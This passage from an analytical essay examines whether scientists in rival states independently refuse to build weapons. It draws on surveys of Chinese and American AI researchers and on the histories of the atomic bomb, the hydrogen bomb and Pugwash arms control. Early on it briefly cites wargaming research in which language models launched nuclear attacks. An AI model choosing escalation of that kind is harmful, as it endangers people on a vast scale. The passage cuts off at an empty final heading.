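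The article is also weak evidence that people in rival states reach the same conclusions independently, because at least some of Rong and Hu's reasons came from abroad. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and American wargaming research in which language models launched nuclear attacks. It is unclear how many of their colleagues agree with them. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in PLA writing on AI, which turned in 2025 and 2026 to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

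The absence of open refusal from these journals is hard to interpret because China limits public dissent. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Open criticism of the PLA could damage a career, so Bresnick treats an author's recommendation that China develop some technology as a sign that the author thinks it is lacking. Censorship probably affects some objections more than others. An editor has little reason to block a paper on unreliable target recognition, since it can help the PLA, but an article urging engineers to stop work would be far riskier to write and print. Chinese journals could therefore publish mainly technical concerns even if many of their readers had moral objections.

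### Researchers trained in China and in the United States

A fairer comparison would ask civilian researchers in both countries the same question. Zhang and colleagues came close, since they asked everyone in their sample the same questions, but very few respondents were in China. When they asked people working in China or the United States how much they trusted the Chinese military, only six of the 66 answers came from China. They also did not break down by country their published results on resigning, protesting and avoiding projects. Aiken and colleagues surveyed only people at US companies. So none of these surveys shows whether researchers in China are as ready to refuse as researchers in the United States.

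Zhang and colleagues compared opinions by the country of a respondent's first degree, regardless of where that person later worked. The table gives the averages. Opinions of military work range from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), and ratings of importance and trust range from 0 to 3.

| Question | First degree in China | First degree in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on autonomous weapons | −0.89 | −1.24 |
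| Researchers working on surveillance | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Researchers working on military logistics | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Importance of treaties to prevent misuse of autonomous weapons | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Trust in the Chinese military to shape AI for the public good | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Trust in the US military to do so | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Chinese-trained and American-trained researchers both opposed work on autonomous weapons. The Chinese-trained group was slightly less opposed, but only 41 of its members answered this question, compared with 65 in the American-trained group, and the gap of 0.35 points is within the margin of error of about 0.45. European graduates were the most opposed, at −1.46. The Chinese-trained group considered treaties on autonomous weapons at least as important as the American-trained group did. The two groups differed more clearly on surveillance, where the Chinese-trained group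 leaned slightly towards support.

These results support similar deliberation, but less strongly than they seem to. The survey asked respondents about the military of the country where they worked, so a graduate of a Beijing university who had moved to California was judging work for the US military and might have answered differently about the PLA. People who emigrate, publish at international conferences and answer foreign surveys may also differ from the engineers the PLA hires.

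Neither group trusted either military much, and each trusted the rival's military less than its own country's, though these answers come from groups of only 15 to 24 people. This distrust could make restraint harder, because two researchers who hold the same view of autonomous weapons may still each expect the other's armed forces to build them. In an assurance game, that expectation is enough to make building the better choice.

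In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) report on an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, some of whom Chinese laboratories may later hire. About 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

The Chinese students were less keen on a moratorium. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 35% were in favour and 43% against. In an American poll the year before, 58% to 61% of adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. The Chinese survey covered students at two elite universities, while the American poll covered adults in general, so the comparison cannot show how American students would have answered. The Chinese students were optimistic about AI generally. Four in five expected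 it to do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race.

The survey did not ask about military work, and students who support cooperation with the United States might still take a job at a weapons laboratory. Politics may also have affected the answers. The students replied anonymously but had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities can lead people to give acceptable answers. Support for cooperation and regulation matched the Chinese government's position. The low support for a pause is harder to attribute to caution about foreigners or officials, since that question was mainly about technology.

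Zhang and colleagues published no separate results for Russian researchers, and the studies of expert writing cover only China. These sources therefore do not show how many Russian engineers would refuse to build an autonomous weapon, or why.

### Whether a rival's weapons change people's minds

Public opinion is only indirect evidence about researchers, who know more about the technology and may be asked to build it. But pollsters have asked large samples in China and the United States identical questions about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, starting in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

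In all three countries, the least acceptable use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating was 4.98 in China, 4.31 in the United States and 3.89 in the United Kingdom, the only country where it fell below the midpoint of 4. Using AI to find supply routes in satellite images scored above 5 in all three. The paper advises caution in comparing national averages, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The ranking of uses is more reliable, and it resembles the ranking in Zhang's survey, where machines that kill by themselves also had the least support.

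On average, Chinese respondents agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, but they also considered the autonomous defence system appropriate. Both scores were 4.98 out of 7. Perhaps they made an exception because the system was defensive. An engineer who opposes autonomous weapons in a survey could make the same exception if a ministry offered her work on a system to protect a city.

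Opinion on military AI differed far more within countries than between them, with differences between countries accounting for only about 5% of the variation in support. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find like-minded people in a rival state, but it also means that each state has many citizens who approve of military AI.

People's views also depend on what rivals do. Gallup found in 2025 that American support for AI weapons rose from 39% to 53% if a rival was building them. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest this may be because people who think AI is dangerous do not want to face an enemy that has it when their own side does not, but their data cannot test this. Joint restraint can be popular for the same reason. In a 2023 poll that Corvino and Li cite, 59% of American voters supported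 an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20% did not.

Researchers might also be swayed by what rivals do, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask about this. One way to find out would be to survey two groups of engineers, telling one that most of their counterparts abroad had refused to build a weapon and the other that most were building it, and compare how many in each group would refuse.

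Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make American engineers more willing to take Pentagon work. Of the 53 who already felt positive about it, 40% chose a greater threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% of the 33 who felt negative. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the most reluctant engineers would keep refusing even if a rival continued its military work. If so, their refusal would be sincere and lasting, but it would give the rival little reason to stop, and the same threat would make their more willing colleagues readier to replace them.

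## Nuclear scientists deciding without contact, 1939 to 1955

Surveys record what researchers say they would do, but nuclear physicists in rival states twice had to decide whether to help develop a new weapon, with little idea of what their counterparts were doing. In 1939 the discovery of nuclear fission raised the prospect of an atomic bomb, and in 1949 the United States considered whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Letters, minutes and memoirs that have since come out on both sides make it possible to compare the rivals' reasoning.

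### Szilard's appeal for silence

In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was living in New York, realised that if each split released two or more neutrons, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to look for such neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and raised the idea of withholding results.

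Joliot-Curie did not reply, and on 18 March *Nature* published his team's finding that fission releases neutrons. Physicists at Columbia University, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi, had seen the same effect but asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of the month another émigré physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a more precise plan. Authors would still submit their papers, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists were willing to cooperate.

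The Paris team refused, calling the plan reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported related experiments in Washington. Their belief in open science and wish to be first probably mattered too. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons, and the Columbia papers also came out that month. Within days, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any other, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage.

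Joliot-Curie was a committed anti-fascist and had read Szilard's reasons, yet he came to the opposite conclusion. The plan also had the weakness of Bob Wolf's button game, in which a single press leaves everyone who refrained with nothing. Once the Paris group published, the physicists in New York protected very little by staying silent.

### How silence gave the secret away

War made secrecy easier. In October 1939 Joliot-Curie's team left its latest results in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. American journals kept publishing until June 1940, when two Berkeley researchers described element 93, a step towards making plutonium for bombs. British scientists protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay any that might help an enemy, though no law required them to agree.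 Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because a few editors controlled the main journals and the authors now shared a fear of Germany.

Some accounts credit the embargo with delaying the German reactor. Szilard had persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead of graphite. The historian Mark Walker gives the embargo less weight, because German officials knew that impurities might explain Bothe's result but thought purer graphite would be too expensive.

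The same lack of publications alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to the American project. Flyorov had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and in early 1942 he was serving in the air force. In a university library in Voronezh, he looked for foreign responses to the discovery and found none. Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and the leading scientists in the field no longer appeared in them. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

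A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong a clue the physicists' silence could be. Suppose Flyorov at first put the chance of a secret American project at 20%. Suppose also that the leading physicists had a 90% chance of ceasing to publish on fission if the project existed, and a 10% chance of doing so because of other war work if it didn't. Their silence should then have raised his estimate to about 69%. To avoid giving this clue, the Americans would have had to keep publishing harmless papers under the same names.

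Flyorov was right, but the letter was probably not decisive. Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941, and Stalin approved only a small programme in September 1942. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British project, made the reverse inference about Germany in 1941. He went through lists of lecture courses at German universities and found most physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, which suggested, correctly, that Germany had no crash programme.

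Szilard wanted scientists to stop publishing to slow a rival down. But an outsider cannot tell whether scientists who have stopped publishing have also stopped working, and in wartime Flyorov naturally assumed that they were continuing in secret.

### Whether German physicists held back

Germany never came close to a bomb, and after the war some of its physicists suggested that conscience was part of the reason. In 1945 Britain detained ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August they heard the news of Hiroshima. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe it. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, at first doubted that the Allies had an atomic bomb at all. That evening he estimated that a bomb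 would need about a ton of uranium-235, which is far more than a bomb requires. He also said that in 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg deliberately steered officials away from a bomb. The best evidence for this is a message that the physicist Fritz Houtermans sent to the United States in 1941, through a refugee colleague, saying that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. But the message is secondhand evidence of Heisenberg's intentions, and most specialists reject Powers's account. Walker stresses that German Army Ordnance had concluded by early 1942 that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), argues that Heisenberg had misunderstood the physics. Max von Laue, a detainee who had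 not worked on the project, later recalled that Weizsäcker led the others in agreeing on a version of events after Hiroshima. Laue also recalled hearing no mention of ethics.

Even sincere restraint by German physicists would have had no effect on the Allies, who did not know of it. Heisenberg visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and later said he had hoped that physicists on both sides would agree not to build atomic bombs. But Bohr remembered hearing that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that virtually no scientist on the Allied side challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat.

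### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a closer test of whether scientists without contact deliberate in similar ways, because American scientists argued about whether to build it while Soviet scientists were working on the same problem. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which the Americans called the Super, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and its power has no obvious upper limit. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, among others, pressed for a crash programme to build one. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

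The committee met on 29 and 30 October, with one of its nine members abroad. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted its report at length in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The members recommended more fission bombs, including tactical ones, and supported work on the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. But all eight members present hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, and they opposed an all-out American effort to develop it.

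Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that a bomb of unlimited power could serve only to destroy vast areas and slaughter civilians, and so might become "a weapon of genocide". By abstaining, the United States could set an example and place some limits on total war. An American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building the weapon, they wrote, and if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

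Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion that called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing it, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to proceed. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect the tests that a serious programme required. If someone cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

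These two opinions imply different payoffs. The majority thought the weapon's dangers outweighed any military advantage, whoever else had it. On that view, abstaining is best whatever the rival does, regardless of how closely the rival's scientists resemble one's own. Fermi's position was closer to an assurance game. According to Galison and Bernstein, he reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the Super if the Soviets did, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building it even then.

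Galison and Bernstein also found that most of the leading participants changed their minds, some repeatedly. Fermi recommended postwar work on the Super in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, urged it again from early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Events explain some of these reversals, but the reversals still make one physicist's refusal poor evidence that a stranger would refuse. A prediction about Soviet physicists based on their likeness to Fermi would have depended on the year in which his view was taken.

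### Truman's decision and the first test

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the hydrogen bomb decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against a crash programme, and President Truman asked three senior officials to advise him. One of them, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought an American example might restrain the Soviet Union. Bundy found that neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

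The three officials saw Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Truman did not ask whether Soviet physicists might be unwilling to build a hydrogen bomb. He announced the same day that American work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between racing and abstaining alone, but was troubled that nobody had offered Truman a third option. Fermi and Rabi's proposal was close to a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have checked from outside the other's territory. Yet there is no record that anyone asked the two physicists to develop the idea, and no sign that Acheson studied it. The committee kept its deliberations secret, as instructed, and Rabi later regretted that its members had left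 the lobbying to their opponents.

Some of the same scientists tried again before the first test. In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, Bundy was its secretary, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. The panel urged the government not to carry out the test that autumn. Bush made the case to Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement.

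On 1 November the United States exploded a device code-named Mike, which released the energy of ten million tons of TNT, about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. Bush testified in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of "the only type of agreement that I thought was possible with Russia". His reasoning, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews (1990) in *The H-Bomb*, was that an agreement to make no more tests would have been self-policing, because each side would have known at once if the other broke it. Once the Americans had shown that the weapon worked, the Soviets could have joined only by accepting permanent inferiority.

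### What Soviet physicists thought

By the time Oppenheimer's committee met, Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was more than a year old. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes how Andrei Sakharov joined it. He had declined to work on the atomic bomb in 1946 and again in 1947 because he did not want to give up fundamental science or leave his mentor, the physicist Igor Tamm. An American who heard of these refusals might have mistaken them for moral objections. In June 1948 the authorities told Tamm to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and Sakharov joined his group. He soon proposed a new design, the "layer cake".

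Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, but he devoted himself to the work willingly. He enjoyed the physics and had an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable". According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he believed he was building up his country's strength to keep the peace after a devastating war. He later described his outlook in those years as practically a mirror image of Teller's, with the USSR in place of the USA.

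This is good evidence of similar deliberation, but the American whom Sakharov resembled was Teller, who wanted to build the bomb. Each man thought a rival could not be trusted to be the only one with such a weapon. A closer match in their reasoning therefore made it more certain that both sides would proceed.

Other Soviet physicists may have been less willing. Pyotr Kapitsa left the atomic project in 1945. Lev Landau, one of the country's leading theorists, did calculations for the hydrogen bomb but gave up the work after Stalin died in 1953, telling a colleague that he was no longer afraid. The Americans could not see this reluctance, and it did not stop the Soviet weapons program.

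Sakharov also doubted that American restraint would have changed Soviet policy. He wrote in the *Memoirs* that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the nuclear programme, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He believed that if the Americans had abandoned or suspended their work, the Soviet leaders would have seen either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case, they would have guarded against a trap and exploited the opening as soon as they could. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), he dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea that the two countries might agree not to build the weapon.

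Sakharov wrote this some thirty years later, and in 1949 he was a junior physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions. But by the time he wrote it he was a persecuted dissident who had campaigned for arms control, and a story of Soviet scientists ready to join a pledge would have suited him better. The documents do not contradict him, though they suggest that American decisions affected the pace. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the development of two hydrogen bomb designs. The announcement may have hurried the Soviet programme, which would have gone ahead without it.

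Soviet scientists came to share some of the American committee's fears only after both countries had tested fusion devices. In spring 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The leadership did not publish it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Sakharov's turning point* (2014), links Sakharov's change of mind to the test of the first full Soviet hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The blast killed a soldier and a small girl. At a dinner afterwards, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would explode only over test sites. The marshal in charge answered with a bawdy joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

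### York's case that restraint was safe anyway

Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the claim that Soviet scientists would have joined a pledge, or that Stalin would have let them. It does not show that the United States would have been worse off for abstaining. York argued that it would not have been, even assuming that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint.

In York's alternative history, the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 but improves its fission bombs and continues with the booster, as the committee had advised. The Soviets proceed as they really did and test Sakharov's layer cake in August 1953. The Americans detect the test, start a crash programme and test a true hydrogen bomb in roughly two to three years. The real layer cake yielded 400 kilotons, almost 30 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, according to sakharov.space. But an American panel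 judged from the debris that it was not a true hydrogen bomb, since fusion supplied no more than 20% of its power, according to the Nuclear Museum.

York considered two versions, which differ in how soon the Soviets reach a true hydrogen bomb.

| Test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
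| Soviet layer cake | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst version, the United States would have been somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a gap of a few months would not matter, because a country typically needs several years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, and the Americans had more production capacity. They would also have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which they did test in November 1952. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so about seven of these bombs could devastate as much ground as one ten-megaton hydrogen bomb.

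York also thought that delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He thought the chance that they would have avoided the weapon altogether was much less than even, but that the possible gain was worth a small risk.

York's most probable version depends on what the Soviets learned from Mike. He assumed that without the test they would have had neither proof that a much bigger bomb was possible nor clues from the fallout. The physicist Hans Bethe, whom Hirsch and Mathews interviewed, agreed that a competent group could have deduced from the debris that the fusion fuel had been highly compressed, which was the key to the design. Britain did learn this from Soviet debris. But Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after Mike to look for traces, and that a chemist absent-mindedly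 poured the concentrated sample down the drain. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, by the weapon designers Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), discusses Hirsch and Mathews's article, and Khariton maintained that Soviet laboratories had got nothing useful from the fallout. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* concludes that the evidence on how the Soviets found the design is only circumstantial. If they found it without American help, York's extra delay of two or three years shrinks or disappears, but his worst version already allows for that.

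York's American dates are less certain than he made them sound. The design that Truman ordered in 1950 did not work. In a secret history from 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, Bethe attributed the successful design of 1951 to "a series of accidents". One was the choice of a particular device for a test code-named George. York described George as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb and as crucial to the Super programme. Without that programme, the Americans might not have run George and might have taken longer than York allowed to find the right idea. York's answer is that by 1953 they would have had better computers, results from the booster test and broader political support. A discovery that depended on luck might also have taken the Soviets longer. If the Soviets alone had been lucky, the United States would have had to depend on its fission bombs for years rather than months.

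Lewis Strauss, the atomic energy commissioner who had first proposed a crash programme, doubted that the Soviets would have given the United States time to catch up. Bundy thought York had refuted this on technical grounds, but that York's argument was not politically persuasive. A president who had abstained would have suffered the heaviest political damage once the Soviets appeared to have made a breakthrough. The layer cake test of August 1953 would have looked like a breakthrough, whatever the experts said about its fusion yield. An elected government can find restraint too politically risky even when it is militarily safe, particularly when the calculations that show it to be safe are secret.

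A test ban would have required less of the Americans, because they could have resumed work as soon as they detected a Soviet explosion. It needed Stalin's signature, but not like-minded Soviet physicists or a president willing to abstain alone. Sakharov thought Stalin's agreement was out of the question. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and nobody asked him. In 1963, when both countries already had the hydrogen bomb, Khrushchev's government accepted an atmospheric test ban that relied on the same kind of detection from a distance.

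## How scientists in rival states have influenced one another

In 1949 Fermi and Rabi could not ask Soviet physicists what they thought of their proposed pledge. Such conversations became possible in July 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in 1955, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The Pugwash conferences continued, and scientists who met there later held smaller, private talks.

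### From the meeting room to the leader

Five steps must succeed before one side's experts can change what the other side's government does. Experts from both sides must meet often enough to trust one another, and they must agree on the main facts and on what their terms mean. Some of the other side's experts must then change their minds and take the new argument to someone powerful at home, and that person must have a use for it. If each step had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in six.

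In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Adler (1992) used the idea of an epistemic community, a group of experts who share values and standards for judging evidence, to explain how nuclear arms control began. The community was American and included strategists at RAND and scientists who advised the White House. Its members developed a theory of how rivals could make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons. The US government chose this theory as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two states built them into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The members did not agree on everything, and Adler describes several factions with common opponents.

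In this account, the US government itself did much of the persuading. Soviet leaders would have heard the theory from American negotiators even if no American scientist had ever gone to Moscow.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista gives more weight to direct contact between scientists. Soviet leaders listened mainly when a scientist they respected could reach them, and when events had already made them willing to consider a change. An earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995), found that openness did not always help. Before 1989, few Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, but a leader who accepted their advice could impose it on everyone else. After 1989, scientists could campaign more freely but had less success in getting their policies carried out.

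### The case against missile defences

The ABM Treaty restricted weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The argument for this ban, which many people found odd, is that defences can encourage a first strike. Suppose Arvia and Belmar each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, and whichever strikes first can destroy 80 of the other's. The victim can still fire 20 missiles at the attacker's cities, which is enough to deter an attack. Then suppose each side builds a defence that can stop 30 warheads. It would stop all 20 of the victim's remaining missiles, but only 30 of the 100 in a surprise attack. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire first.

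The defences would also encourage both sides to build more missiles. To get 20 warheads through them after a first strike, Arvia would need 50 surviving missiles. If the strike still destroyed four-fifths of its force, Arvia would have to start with 250 missiles instead of 100.

American scientists had reached this view at home. Jerome Wiesner, who advised Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, had helped run a government study of nuclear defence in 1957. It convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort. But Soviet planners still hoped to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they were unfamiliar with the argument for making first strikes less attractive. The Soviet Union had also begun building a missile defence around Moscow.

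In January 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet delegation, was sceptical. That June, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, a smaller group met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to begin a joint study that the biochemist Paul Doty chaired and the Ford Foundation funded. Later that year Millionshchikov was more sympathetic to the argument, and Americans who knew him credited the private meetings. Von Hippel (1989) wrote in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, later helped persuade their government of the case against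 missile defences.

Millionshchikov's change of mind is better evidence of influence than similar opinions alone would be, because he doubted the argument when he first heard it. Some other Soviet critics of missile defence never attended Pugwash and reached their view by thinking independently and reading American publications.

The Soviet government also heard the idea from American officials. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large missile defences. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin as recalling that Foster put the cost of an American system at $15 billion to $20 billion or more.

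Moscow's position began to change in private before it changed in public. The former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, recalls that in March 1966 Dobrynin received instructions to sound out the Americans on limiting missile defences, provided they also limited offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about linking the two. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the dangers of missile defences to a "bemused" Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Kosygin still argued against limits.

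### Three days in Moscow

Millionshchikov had tried since late 1966 to arrange talks in Moscow on missile defences, but at first he could not get clearance, which he blamed on the growing war in Vietnam. The talks took place from 28 to 30 December 1967, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records what the participants said. Doty led seven Americans, including Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and, as the National Security Archive notes, a White House consultant. The ten Soviet participants included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, who had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945.

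Each side already had a name for a nuclear force just large enough to deter an attack. The Americans called it a "minimum deterrent" and the Soviets a "minimum umbrella". Wiesner said he had once envisioned 100 to 200 rockets on each side, enough to reassure both even if one had badly misjudged the other's numbers.

They also compared explanations of the arms race. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether the Americans meant that missile defences had led to missiles with several warheads. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said yes, and added that the United States was perhaps overreacting. Ruina said that Soviet statements about missile defence had made it hard for American opponents of such systems to win the argument at home. Soviet restraint would therefore have given them a better case.

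The Americans had moved towards the Soviet position as well. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, and contrasted this with what they had said at Udaipur. Wiesner explained that in 1964 the Americans were only beginning to assess missile defences. He also said the US government was willing to discuss both kinds of weapon officially, so the government had shifted as well as the scientists.

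The Vietnam War nearly overshadowed the talks. Kapitsa called it a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov personally could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was doing something that might lead to a military confrontation. Yet in mid-1968, while the war continued, the Soviet government agreed to official negotiations. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. The treaty, signed in May 1972, allowed each country two missile-defence sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. By then Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser, and Shchukin had served on the Soviet negotiating team.

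### Whether the scientists made the difference

The order of events fits at least three explanations. Soviet scientists may have persuaded their leaders. The two governments may have used the scientists to explore or present policies they had already chosen. Or the leaders may have wanted a treaty for other reasons and given the scientists little attention. Different documents would support each explanation.

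| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| The scientists persuaded the leaders | Reports from Pugwash delegates that reached the leaders before they decided, and notes in which leaders or their aides used those arguments |
| Governments used the scientists as a channel or as cover | Decisions that predate the meetings, and instructions to delegates on what to say or find out |
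| The leaders would have acted anyway | Earlier assessments that wrote off the Moscow system, and minutes that give cost or diplomacy as the reason for a treaty |

Some evidence supports the second explanation. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), members of the American group met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency three weeks before they went to Moscow. Almost all the specialists on the Soviet Union at the meeting thought the trip would be most useful if it helped bring the Soviet government into official talks. In Moscow, Doty said that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, although its members spoke as individuals.

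The Soviet state controlled its delegates more tightly. In the Communist Party's archive, Evangelista found a January 1960 letter in which the head of the Academy of Sciences and a colleague proposed sending a delegation to a Pugwash meeting on nuclear testing. The Party's Secretariat took up the proposal the next month. In the early years the government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. But delegates chosen by a government can still return with different views, and a government that monitors them will also hear the arguments they bring back.

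The third explanation is harder to rule out. By 1972 the Soviet leadership had reason to doubt that the Moscow system would ever work well, and it wanted an arms control success with the United States. If its advisers had already given up on missile defence, it lost little by signing a treaty. If some were still optimistic, the scientists' warning that even a working defence could be dangerous may have been decisive. Evangelista favours the second possibility, but there is very little direct evidence of what advice the leaders received. According to notes of a 1994 interview, preserved in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

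Soviet officials came to use the American argument in public and in private, but this is only weak evidence that it convinced them. Suppose there was a 90% chance that they would use it if it had convinced them, and a 70% chance if they merely wanted to show the Americans that they were ready to negotiate. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability that they were convinced from 50% to only about 56%.

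Pugwash and related meetings probably changed the minds of some influential Soviet scientists. They may also have made Soviet leaders readier to accept limits on missile defences, but nobody has shown that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty depended on them. The treaty also had a limited effect on weapons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full attack by the other, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

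### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

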